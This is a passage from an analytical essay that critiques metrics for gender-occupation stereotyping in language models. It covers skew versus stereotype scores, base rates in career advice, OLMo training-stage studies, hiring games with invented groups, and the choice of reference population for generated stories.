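The table shows the gap *d* for four imaginary models in two male-typed and two female-typed jobs. A gap of 0.6 means 80 men and 20 women in 100 stories, −0.2 means 40 men and 60 women, and −1 means 100 women.

| Model | Engineer | Mechanic | Nurse | Receptionist | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype | Conformity rate | Conformity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
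| Stereotyped | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 80% | 4:1 |
| Uniform | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 50% | 1:1 |
| Reversed | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 20% | 1:4 |
| Shifted | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 70% | 7:3 |

In the shifted model, women are the majority in every job, but the jobs are still in the stereotyped order. Men make up 40% of its engineers and mechanics and none of its nurses and receptionists. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the stories of ten real models. The shifted model is the easiest to misread, because a reader who sees mostly women in its engineer stories might conclude that the stereotype has gone.

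Skew doesn't distinguish the shifted model from the uniform model, because it is the same for both. A StereoSet-style score, which counts the items where the stereotypical answer is more probable, wouldn't distinguish them either. Both models would score 50%, because both make women the likelier answer for all four jobs, and women are the stereotypical answer for two of them.

The uniform model has a fairly close real counterpart. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, the models' English news stories had a stereotype score of about 0 and a lean toward women of more than 0.6. When the same models had to complete a short sentence about each job with a gendered word, their stereotype scores were between 0.5 and 0.8.

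Researchers still use scores that cannot distinguish the stereotyped model from the reversed one. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) had six models choose between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical versions of sentences based on Reddit posts, ten times per item. The score is 0 for a five–five split and 1 for ten identical choices, whichever version the model chose. On English items about gender, the average was 0.293 for negative stereotypes and 0.200 for positive ones. The models may have endorsed negative stereotypes more consistently than positive ones, or rejected them more consistently. Sun accurately calls the score a measure of "choice concentration", but could easily have reported a signed average too, since the calculation starts from the number of stereotypical choices.

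Chance affects Sun's score, as it does neutrality. Ten coin flips often split six–four or seven–three, so a model that chose at random would average about 0.246. The three commercial models averaged less than this in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, so their choices were more evenly split than coin flips. One possible reason is that the models tended to pick the first option. If each version came first equally often, always picking it would produce a five–five split.

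### Separating the overall lean from the stereotype

Two numbers, a lean and a tilt, describe each of the four imaginary models. The lean is toward men or women and is the same in every job. The gap is the lean plus the tilt in male-typed jobs, and the lean minus the tilt in female-typed jobs. The shifted model has a lean of −0.6 and a tilt of 0.4, so its gap is −0.2 for engineers and −1 for nurses. When the list has as many male-typed as female-typed jobs, the lean equals the skew and the tilt equals the stereotype score.

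In models this simple, the neutrality score equals the larger of the lean and the tilt, ignoring signs. With a lean of −0.6, the score is 0.6 whether the tilt is 0.4, 0 or −0.4. The tilt can't be larger than 0.4 here because nurses can't be more than 100% women. In general, a strong lean leaves little room for conformity or its opposite.

This ceiling matters for an early finding about real models. De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues pointed out in *Stereotype and Skew* (2021) that a model that gives every worker a male pronoun is heavily biased but doesn't stereotype jobs. They had BERT and related models fill in missing pronouns, and measured skew and stereotype as differences in F1, a common accuracy score. DistilBERT had a skew of 61.2 points and a stereotype score of 1.3, while RoBERTa had 9.2 and 32.8. The other models they compared fell roughly in between, so they suggested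 a trade-off between the two forms of bias.

Arithmetic probably explains part of this trade-off. If half of the correct pronouns are male, a model that always answers "he" has an F1 of about 67 for men and 0 for women, so its skew is 67 points. DistilBERT was close to that limit, so it could hardly treat jobs differently. But a model with no skew can also have a stereotype score of zero, so developers who reduce one need not increase the other.

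If the job list is unbalanced, a model's lean affects its stereotype score. With three male-typed jobs and one female-typed job, the uniform model's score becomes (−0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = −0.3, and its conformity rate falls from 50% to 35%, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The shifted model's score falls from 0.4 to 0.1 on the same list, which hides most of its stereotyping.

*EuroGEST* (2025), a study of gender stereotypes in European languages, removes the lean. It estimates each model's default rate of masculine outputs by averaging over seven masculine and seven feminine stereotypes, then measures how far the rate for each stereotype is from that default. The same correction works for the imaginary models. Men make up 20% of the shifted model's characters, so the share of men is 20 points above the default among its engineers and 20 points below among its nurses. In the uniform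 model, every job matches the default.

Without a correction, the same tilt can also give different results for men and women. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German outputs, measures the share of male characters, and separately of female characters, that came from prompts with the matching stereotype. When a model favoured one gender overall, this share was higher for the other gender. For example, the shifted model produces 80 men in 400 stories, all of them engineers or mechanics, so the share for men is 100%. Only 200 of its 320 women are nurses or receptionists, so the share for women is 62.5%.

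### The base rate in career advice

An overall lean can be just as misleading when the prompt states a person's gender and the model chooses the job. *Contaminated Collaboration* scores career advice by its Stereotype Congruence Rate, which measures how often a job's type matches the graduate's gender. Before working with students, the researchers tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that differed in their system prompts. They instructed the neutral version to base its advice on experience, skills and interests, and the biased version to suggest stereotyped jobs and deny any bias. Each version wrote career plans from four biographies of fictional graduates, using 100 men's names and 100 women's names.

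| Assistant | Graduates | Male-typed job | Female-typed job | Neutral job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 400 men | 270 | 3 | 127 |
| Neutral | 400 women | 270 | 11 | 119 |
| Biased | 400 men | 218 | 0 | 182 |
| Biased | 400 women | 0 | 374 | 26 |

These counts give the two rates mentioned earlier, (270 + 11)/800 = 0.351 for the neutral assistant and (218 + 374)/800 = 0.740 for the biased one. To interpret them, we need to know what an adviser who ignored gender would have scored with the same mix of jobs.

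The neutral assistant recommended 540 male-typed and 14 female-typed jobs. A gender-blind adviser recommending the same jobs would on average give half of each type to men and half to women. That would produce 270 matches among the men and 7 among the women, for a total of 277 and a rate of 0.346. The neutral assistant had 281 matches, only four more, so its rate comes almost entirely from the mix of jobs. Men got male-typed jobs because nearly everyone who didn't get a neutral job got a male-typed one.

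For the biased assistant, the same calculation gives 109 + 187 = 296 matches, or a rate of 0.37. The actual number was 592, twice as many.

If there are as many men as women, the blind rate is always half the share of jobs that are not neutral. An adviser who ignored gender would score 0.5 if no jobs were neutral and 0 if all of them were, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the raw rate. The neutral assistant's gap was zero for male-typed jobs and 2 percentage points for female-typed ones. The biased assistant's gaps were 54.5 and 93.5 points. The difference between the actual rate and the blind rate is a quarter of the sum of the two gaps, so the gaps account for everything in the rate that reflects unequal treatment.

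The raw rate for men alone can be misleading. The assistant told to stereotype gave male-typed jobs to 54.5% of men, compared with 67.5% under the neutral prompt. Someone who tested only male names would have concluded that the biased prompt reduced conformity.

Economists have long measured such gaps with the index of dissimilarity, which Duncan and Duncan introduced in 1955. According to *Consistent Segregation Metrics* (2025), it is the most widely used measure of occupational segregation by gender. The index is half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of all men and the share of all women who work in each occupation. It is 0 if men and women are spread across occupations in the same way and 1 if they have no occupations in common. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) applies it to models' choices of job candidates. For the three categories in the table above, the index is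 0.02 for the neutral assistant and 0.935 for the biased one.

The index has no direction, so an assistant that sent men to female-typed jobs and women to male-typed jobs could also score 0.935. It also doesn't show that the neutral assistant recommended male-typed jobs to most people of both genders. Whether that is a problem depends on the reference and on whether the biographies made those jobs a sensible choice. A good report would give both the signed gap and the overall mix of jobs.

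Base rates also weaken the same paper's suggestion that a well-configured model may reduce stereotyping. Students who wrote career plans without AI had a congruence rate of 0.450, compared with 0.390 for those who used the neutral assistant. The groups had only 40 and 41 students, and the difference was far from significant. The difference also reverses, with rates of 0.500 and 0.512, if a 55% majority is enough for a job to count as typed, because project managers, management consultants and journalists then count as male-typed.

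### Bias without an existing stereotype

All of these calculations need a stereotype key, but a model can also treat groups unequally when the groups are new to it and so no key could exist.

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a hiring game from psychology. The model plays a consultant in a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The model picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and scores a point if it did. The 20 jobs fall into four classes according to how warm and how competent people think the workers are, with doctors high on both and janitors low on both. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so no group is better suited to any job.

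Wu and colleagues measured unequal treatment by calculating the entropy of each group's distribution over the four job classes and subtracting the average from the maximum of 2 bits. This stratification index is 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if each group is confined to a single class. Random hiring gives 0.25 rather than 0, because ten or so hires per group are rarely spread evenly. Human players reached 0.84, the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

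The likely mechanism is too little exploration. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, the model tends to keep hiring Tufa doctors, so it gets no evidence that the others would have done as well. At a 90% success rate, this doesn't reduce the number of successful hires, so the model has little incentive to change. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, most models spread the groups more evenly, though seldom as evenly as random hiring. Asking models to be fair helped only sometimes. With a bonus for variety in hiring, almost all of them spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would, with Google's Gemini the exception. Such a bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups' success rates do differ.

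The models might make the Tufa doctors in one run and janitors in the next, so they did not just have a fixed preference about the names. Wu and colleagues compared each group's jobs across 30 runs, using a divergence that is 0 when the pattern is the same every time and at most 1. The average was 0.52, close to the 0.47 for humans. Much of the bias would cancel out when averaged over many runs, but the applicants in any one run would still face it.

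The check for prior associations is less convincing. Wu and colleagues collected 400 first choices per model and calculated the stratification index for them. All the scores were below 0.25, but that is the random level for 40 hires, and for 400 it would be only about 0.02. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.234 when it answered without reasoning first, so it may have begun with some association between names and jobs. Its patterns in that condition were also unusually similar across runs, with a divergence of 0.30.

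Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, report something similar among model-based agents that worked together and talked about one another. The agents had numbers instead of names, and each had an 80% chance of success at every task. Within a run, the agents came to associate particular colleagues with particular jobs, but across all runs the associations were spread almost evenly. Guo and Xu call these associations stereotypes, but "reputations" would be more accurate because they concern individual agents rather than members of a group.

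Results from such games may not carry over to decisions where an agent must give something up to favor its group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents in arbitrarily named groups gave more points to their own group. When the agents could keep the points for themselves, the median effect of the label fell from about 6 points to about 2.

Wu and colleagues also ran their game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants in place of the invented groups, and used jobs that Americans associate with each, such as programmers for Asians and housekeepers for Hispanics. The stratification index for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash was between 1.21 and 1.52, about as high as with the invented groups. But the divergence between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, so the models produced much the same pattern each time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly reproducing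 familiar associations. That is very plausible, though a repeated pattern need not be the stereotyped one. A conformity rate that used the job categories as a key would show whether it was, but the paper doesn't report one.

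## Stories about workers: more women, but the same ranking of jobs

In the stories Chen and colleagues collected, the results for ten real models are close to those of the shifted model above. The prompt asked for a story opening and setting, and for the full name of a main character with a given job. It didn't mention gender, so it gave no obvious sign of what the test was about.

Women led at least 80% of the stories in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men did so in only 5. Across all jobs, women typically led between 65% and just over 80% of a model's stories. In the median job, men led fewer than 20% of the stories, and for some models fewer than 10%. The median male share is 47.3% in the American workforce and 56.5% in the human ratings. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-generated animal stories, Spillner also found that women were overrepresented in ChatGPT's stories,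 both in female-typed fields and in some male-typed ones.

Chen and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether two lists agree, for every pair of jobs, on which job is more male. Tau is the share of pairs on which the lists agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. The 106 jobs make 5,565 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.72 means the lists agree on 86% of pairs, and a tau of 0.62 means they agree on 81%.

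| Model | Men's share minus workforce share (average, points) | Tau with human ratings | Tau with labour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.0 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −14.0 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −28.4 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −17.2 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | −21.8 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −22.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
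| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

In every model's stories, men make up a smaller share of workers than they do in the workforce. Chen and colleagues also report the average deviation from the human ratings, but this adds no information about the models. For every model, it is about 5.4 points lower than the deviation from the labour data, because the ratings and the labour data differ by that much on average.

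How strongly a model leans toward women does not predict how well its ranking of jobs matches the human ratings. Gemma 2 9B has one of the strongest leans, yet its ranking matches far better than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which leans much less. A developer who looked only at the first column would probably pick the wrong model as the more stereotyped one. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

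### Beliefs or the workforce?

All ten rankings are closer to the human ratings than to the labour data. Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect what people believe about jobs more than who does them. This may be true, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the lean towards women.

One problem is that the two benchmarks resemble each other. *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) collected people's estimates of the share of men and women in 422 occupations and compared them with real figures, mostly from the British government, for the 205 occupations that had usable ones. The estimates and the real figures had similar averages and were highly correlated, with some notable exceptions. A model that copied either benchmark would therefore match the other fairly well too.

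It is also unclear whether people's beliefs about who does a job are shaped by the workforce or help shape it. People may form these beliefs by noticing who does the job, but Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016), in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, warn that their data can't establish this. *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios* describes the opposite line of reasoning, in which children absorb stereotypes early and later choose careers that fit them, so that the workforce is itself a measure of stereotypes.

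The labour data can't rank jobs that share a row, such as writer and author, while the human ratings score each job separately. This may lower the labour data's match with any model's ranking. The ratings are also from 2003 and the labour figures from 2023. Models learn from text written over many years, so labour figures from 2003 might match their rankings better than those from 2023. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

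Finally, some of the differences are small. For GPT-4o, the two values of tau are 0.57 and 0.54, which means agreement on 78% and 77% of pairs. The paper's significance tests show that each correlation is above zero, but they don't test whether one is larger than the other. All ten models differ in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real difference, but it is weaker than ten independent results would be because seven of the models come from Google and all ten were tested on the same jobs and benchmarks. The data do support the claim that the models rank jobs in a stereotyped order, whichever benchmark is used.

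### Where the extra women come from

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training increased the share of women, because the much older GPT-2 XL wrote mostly about men. A better test would follow a single model through its training, which is possible only if the developer publishes the intermediate versions. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these for its OLMo models.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared four versions of OLMo 3 7B in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. The first is the base model, which has no post-training. The second adds supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million requests and answers, the third adds training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the fourth adds reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each version wrote 2,400 short narratives about people in 15 jobs without being told their gender.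 A separate language model then inferred the gender from the text. On narratives where the prompt had stated the gender, its inferences matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

The base model already leaned toward women. It gave them a larger share than the workforce does in nearly all of the 84 jobs that the researchers considered for the study. Post-training therefore can't be the whole cause of the lean in this model, though it seems to have strengthened it:

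| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| After training on answer pairs | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

The odds are the number of women per man. Multiplying them by 3.14 raises a 10% share of women to 26%, a 50% share to 76%, and an 80% share to 93%. Post-training as a whole fairly clearly raised the odds, but the intervals overlap so much that it is unclear whether each later stage did.

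A worker's job affected the odds that the worker was a woman far more than the model's training stage did. The odds for a secretary were 8.21 times those for an artist, and the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist, a difference of more than 1,000-fold between secretaries and carpenters. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the base model's occupational stereotypes persist. Their regression can't establish this, because it gives each job a single effect for all four versions of the model and so assumes a stable ranking. The share of women in each job at each stage is better evidence, since male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have women.

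The prompts are a weakness of the study. A base model continues text rather than following instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues worded its prompt differently from the one they gave the other three models. The largest increase came between the base model and the fine-tuned version, which is also where the wording changed. Both prompts also listed gender and ethnicity among the details to fill in, which might encourage a model to write about women. Chen and colleagues' prompt avoided this.

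### Why the fine-tuning data don't explain it

The fine-tuning text is an obvious possible reason for the larger number of women in the stories. Gadhia and colleagues counted its gendered words, such as "she", "father" and "Mrs", and found 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones. There were 7.7% more female words than male ones, so about 52 in every 100 gendered words were female.

If the model learned to copy this balance, it would write about 1.08 women for every man. In a job where the base model made half of the workers women, their share would rise to 52%, whereas odds 2.31 times as high would raise it to 70%. In jobs where the base model already made more than 52% of the workers women, copying the balance would reduce their share. Mentions of the 15 jobs in the data were also mostly male, which should lead the model to write about more men.

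These counts don't fully rule out the fine-tuning data as a cause. Most of the gendered words probably have nothing to do with jobs. Gadhia and colleagues labeled the workers' gender using only the users' requests, but fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to imitate the answers. If the answers contain many fictional women with jobs, the counts by job would miss them.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the public text collection used to train the original OLMo model, for sentences that mention any of 220 jobs. Only 28 of the jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then generated over 3 million texts with the base model and two post-trained versions. Compared with Dolma, the average share of women was 8.5 points lower in the base model's texts, 10.5 points higher after supervised fine-tuning, and 27.1 points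 higher after further training on pairs of answers.

This base model leaned toward men, while OLMo 3's leaned toward women. Different training text or different prompts could explain the difference. The fine-tuning examples were 61% male but still more balanced than Dolma, so they could plausibly have moved the fine-tuned version toward women.

In the next step, where the two post-trained versions received the same prompts, the share of women rose by another 16.6 points, even though the answer pairs also leaned toward men. The average imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. This kind of training makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, so if the rejected answers are more male, it can push a model toward women even when the data has no female majority. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation. It would be worth testing on OLMo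 3, where Gadhia and colleagues examined only the fine-tuning data.

Thaler and colleagues also report a score for "stereotypical association", which fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.21 after fine-tuning and was 0.25 in the final version. Despite its name, the score is half the neutrality score, so the fall shows a move toward parity but not necessarily less conformity to stereotypes.

### The jobs that stayed male

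Post-training raised the share of women more in some fields than in others. In the final version of the original OLMo, the share was 51.8 percentage points higher than in the training text for the life and social sciences and 50.9 points higher for architecture and engineering, but only 10.0 points higher for construction and 7.1 points higher for installation and repair.

Commercial models show a similar divide. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B write biographies and character profiles for 63 occupations. On average, women outnumbered men, and they usually exceeded their share of the workforce. GPT-4o mini and Llama leaned further toward women than GPT-3.5, but the share of women barely changed for technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters. In Gadhia and colleagues' study, carpenters and mechanics were the least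 likely to be women, and the fictional workers in *Generating the Modal Worker* included too many men in manual jobs.

A few manual jobs that stayed male and a few care jobs that were always female could account for much of Chen and colleagues' rank correlations, even if the order of the jobs between them was close to random. Chen and colleagues don't report the correlation without the manual jobs. The results for OLMo 3 suggest that the order would partly hold without them, since the odds that the worker was a woman were much lower for programmers and engineers than for teachers and secretaries. After post-training, though, the share of women in each job in the original OLMo had only a moderate to low correlation with the training text. "A similar ranking" is probably a fairer description than "the same ranking".

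### Choosing between a man and a woman

The lean toward women also appears when a model compares two people directly. *Hire Me or Not?* presents a man and a woman, such as Andrew and Shirley, who are neighbours. For each of 62 jobs, the model first decides which of 15 relevant skills, abilities and areas of knowledge each person has. It then receives its own answers as background and gets three more questions:

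1. Is this person qualified for the job? (The model answers yes or no for each person.)
2. Who is more qualified? (The options are the man, the woman and "unknown".)
3. Who had the job? (The options now include "both" and "neither".)

*Confirmation* is the share of pairs in which the model picks someone in question 2 whom it called qualified in question 1. *Consistency* is the share in which questions 2 and 3 get the same answer. The paper treats low Confirmation as a sign of bias, because the model prefers a person it called unqualified. It also treats high Consistency as a sign of bias, because the model keeps choosing the same person when more neutral answers are available.

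Neither metric specifies which answers are stereotypical, even though the paper presents this as a test of how often models conform to stereotypes. A model that always favoured men could therefore get the same scores as one that always favoured women. The metrics also count caution as bias. If a model answered "unknown" to both questions every time, its Confirmation would be 0 and its Consistency 1, the most biased result possible.

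A third score in the paper does show which gender the model favoured. It covers cases in which the model called neither person qualified but still picked one, and equals the share of picks that favoured the woman minus the share that favoured the man. The table shows some of the jobs for which the paper gives scores for both of OpenAI's models.

| Job | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
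| Piano player | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Doctor | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Driver | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| Athlete | −0.40 | 0.36 |
| Pilot | −0.66 | 0.20 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men as pilots, drivers and mechanics, but strongly favoured women as politicians (0.84) and senators (0.82). Among jobs with scores beyond 0.2 in either direction, the newer GPT-4o mini always favoured women, including as dentists (0.50) and surgeons (0.32). It favoured women as pilots, drivers and athletes, contrary to stereotype.

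*Hire Me or Not?* suggests that post-training may have introduced this new bias, though OpenAI's two models could differ in many other ways. The answer format also affects the results. When question 3 allowed more neutral answers, GPT-4o mini chose "both", "neither" or "unknown" 76% of the time. The paper lists only the jobs with large scores, so readers can't check whether the model still ranks all 62 jobs in a stereotyped order.

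### How models describe women and men

A model could make half of the engineers in its stories women and still describe them in stereotyped ways. *Neutrality Bites* cites Lucy and Bamman, who found that in older stories by GPT-3, descriptions of female characters focused on appearance, while male characters were associated with power.

Mickel and colleagues developed a method for finding such differences when the prompt doesn't state a gender. They sorted the texts by gender, using pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", and kept generating until each job had at least 100 texts about women and 100 about men for each prompt, which took about 1,000 texts per job and prompt on average. For each job and model, they identified the words that were significantly more common in texts about one gender. When GPT-4o mini wrote about engineers, for example, "empowered" and "young" were more common in texts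 about women, and "startup" and "technical" in texts about men.

They also asked the models explicitly for a woman or a man in each job, and found the typical words in those texts. The comparison between the two sets of texts uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. If *S* is a list of typical words from the texts without a stated gender, the score is

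Δ = *D*(*S*, *W*) − *D*(*S*, *M*)

Here *W* and *M* are the typical words for explicitly requested women and men. *D* is the average distance from each word in *S* to the nearest word in the other list. A negative score means *S* is closer to the words for requested women.

In every job and model that Mickel and colleagues could test, the women's words were closer to those for requested women, and the men's words to those for requested men. The difference was significant for all three models (*p* < 10⁻¹⁵). The gap was larger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, but the evidence for that is much weaker (*p* = 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men).

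This is likely because, once a model has named an engineer Sarah, it continues in much the same way as it would if the user had asked for a woman. Adding more women changes how often the model writes "Sarah" but not necessarily what it writes next, so Mickel and colleagues warn that raising the number of women may spread stereotyped portrayals of them more widely.

The method can't cover the jobs with the most uneven gender splits, such as nursing and plumbing, because it requires each gender to make up at least 10% of a job's texts. Fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations met this requirement.

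The score also measures how much descriptions differ by gender, not whether they fit stereotypes, so checking for stereotypes requires looking at the words themselves. Mickel and colleagues sorted the typical words into 1,500 clusters of similar meaning. In 1,346 of these, the words were at least 50% more common for one gender. A high count was likely, because the clusters included only words that already differed by gender in some job. A more useful result is that 30 of the clusters recurred in at least three jobs for every model. Among these, clusters about empathy, yoga, passion, diversity, advocacy, inspiration and awards were typical of women, while one about sports was typical of men.

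Empathy and sports fit familiar stereotypes. Awards don't obviously fit one, and a woman engineer with a prestigious award is arguably counter-stereotypical. Mickel and colleagues draw on sociological research to argue that stories of inspiring women credit success to individual effort and hide the barriers women face, and that linking women with diversity work makes women responsible for removing those barriers. These concerns about harm are reasonable, but measuring stereotype conformity would require a key for traits, such as human ratings of how typical each word is of women.

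Gadhia and colleagues found that when the prompt stated the gender, the base model's narratives about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied in content than those about men. Post-training made the narratives about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women, which ended up 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less varied than those about men. This pattern did not appear when the model chose the gender itself. This last result doesn't contradict Mickel and colleagues, because stories about women could be just as varied as stories about men and still mention empathy more often.

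## Matching the workforce, exaggerating it or following beliefs about it

About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women. If a model writes 100 stories about a nurse and 87 of the nurses are women, the model is both accurate about the workforce and stereotyping. Researchers disagree about which reference to use when judging whether the stories are biased.

If all 100 nurses in a model's stories are women, the stories exaggerate the share of women in the workforce. This can happen even if the model has learned the workforce figures perfectly. With no other information about a nurse, "woman" is the best guess, and it is right about 87% of the time. But making that guess for every nurse produces 100 women, about 13 more than would match the workforce.

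The right answer also depends on the task. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates questions about statistics from judgements about individuals. A model should correctly report which group has the higher employment rate. But if a security guard asks which of four shoppers is a likely thief, the model shouldn't rely on group statistics, and its answers should be spread evenly over the groups. By the same logic, a model should say that most American nurses are women, but shouldn't assume that a woman in a hospital corridor is a nurse.

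Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy conflicts with an even spread of answers. With two options, a model that gives the factual answer 87% of the time can reach at most 56% of the maximum entropy, and a model that always gives it has an entropy of zero. This limit applies only when both scores come from the same answers, so a model can get every statistic right and still spread its guesses about individuals evenly.

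*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) takes a similar view of sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models showed more bias for jobs in which one gender heavily outnumbers the other. The paper treats this as a fault to correct, because a model should get the facts right rather than repeat statistical patterns. For example, if a sentence makes clear that "she" is the doctor, the model should choose the doctor regardless of how many nurses are women.

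A story about an unnamed nurse is harder to judge, because there is no fact to report and no real person to misjudge.

### Which reference should stories have?

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models to create a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the CEOs were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual CEOs and 49.8% of the population, and an even split would be 50%. The outputs are counter-stereotypical by any of these benchmarks, but the figures alone don't determine whether the outputs are fair.

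The case for using the workforce as the target is that the data are public and readers get an accurate picture of who does the job. Zheng and colleagues object that accurate workforce data are not a reason for fiction to copy the workforce. Today's workforce partly results from discrimination and barriers to training and promotion, and a character can do a CEO's job convincingly without having the typical CEO's gender. Zheng and colleagues accept the workforce as a target when copying it is the declared purpose, as in a labour market simulation.

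Parity treats every group alike and doesn't reproduce the effects of past barriers in new stories. Its main problem is that the result depends on how researchers define the categories. If the categories are "Christian" and "other", Christians get half of the characters, but if "Christian" is split into "Catholic" and "Protestant", they get two-thirds. If one religion has nine times as many followers as another, an even split also gives each follower of the smaller religion nine times the weight. Parity can also mislead readers about real jobs. Chen and colleagues warn that correcting for past imbalances can go too far and create new stereotypes, such as that women dominate certain jobs.

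Zheng and colleagues prefer to use the population of the country named in the prompt as the target, with equal weight for each resident. This gives every job the same target and avoids the problem with categories. They acknowledge that this choice assumes a story set in a country should represent the people who live there. Someone could just as reasonably choose the people qualified for the job as the target.

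Another option is to set no target, because an invented nurse has no true gender and so no single story can be wrong. The best objection is that a pattern across thousands of stories can still matter, for instance if no nurse is ever a man.

For gender, parity and population shares give almost the same target, so the argument about nurses is mostly between 50% and 87% women. For race, religion and sexual orientation, the choice between them matters far more. Zheng and colleagues scored 51,840 outputs on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the target) to 1. Scoring the same outputs against equal shares instead of population shares changed a typical score by 0.28 to 0.36. The most defensible approach is probably to choose the reference according to what the text is for, and to state which one was used.

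### Three designs for image search

The same argument arose earlier over search engines. In 2013, Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), collected the top 100 Google image results for a range of jobs and compared 45 of the jobs with labour statistics. They describe three designs that a search engine could adopt:

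- The *stereotype model* exaggerates the workforce. Users might like it, since people in the study preferred images that matched a job's majority gender. But it could make their beliefs about jobs less accurate and narrow their career ambitions.
- The *reality model* matches the workforce. It would have required only small changes to Google's results and might improve people's estimates. It would also keep showing them the existing imbalance.
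- The *balanced model* moves every job toward an even split. Users might rate the results as worse, at least at first, but their view of the jobs might become less stereotyped over time.

Kay and colleagues take no side, but they tested whether search results can change beliefs. People estimated the share of women in a job, then two weeks later saw altered search results and estimated again. Changing the results from all men to all women raised the second estimate by about 7 percentage points. People gave that estimate immediately after seeing the images, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts.

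### Fact-based criteria

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, turned a similar set of options into scores for language models. They call a model "balanced" if it treats men and women alike, "refusing" if it declines to choose, and "statistically aligned" if its choices follow labour statistics. In one test, the model plays an American man or woman and is asked which job is suitable, with a male-typed job, a female-typed job and "unknown" as the options.

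Each job's score is the share of female personas who choose it minus the share of male personas who do. Balance is the average size of these scores, ideally 0. Alignment is the slope of the scores against the share of women in each job's workforce. The ideal slope is 2, because workforce shares run from 0 to 1 and the scores run from −1 to 1.

| Who chose | Average gap (balanced = 0) | Slope (aligned = 2) |
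|---|---|---|
| People in a survey | 0.479 | 1.414 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.500 | 1.946 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.065 | −0.143 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.209 | −0.808 |

Ko and colleagues observed a trade-off between balance and alignment in most models. Some trade-off is unavoidable because, on their 40 jobs, a model that copied the workforce perfectly would have an average gap of about 0.46, while a perfectly balanced model would have a slope of 0. A model can still do badly on both, as Qwen2 did by tending to give women the male-typed jobs and men the female-typed ones.

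The slope is an imperfect measure of how closely a model matches the workforce, because labour statistics give the share of women among nurses, while the test measures how often women and men choose nursing. Suppose 44% of female personas and 6% of male personas choose it. If there are equal numbers of each, 88% of the nurses are women, which matches the figure that Ko and colleagues use. But the job's score is only 0.38, half of the 0.76 needed for perfect alignment.

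Ko and colleagues argue that some responses usually considered biased may be statistically aligned and so not biased. That is fair if the workforce is the reference. But the responses still conform to stereotypes, because a positive slope means that women tend to get the jobs where women are already common.

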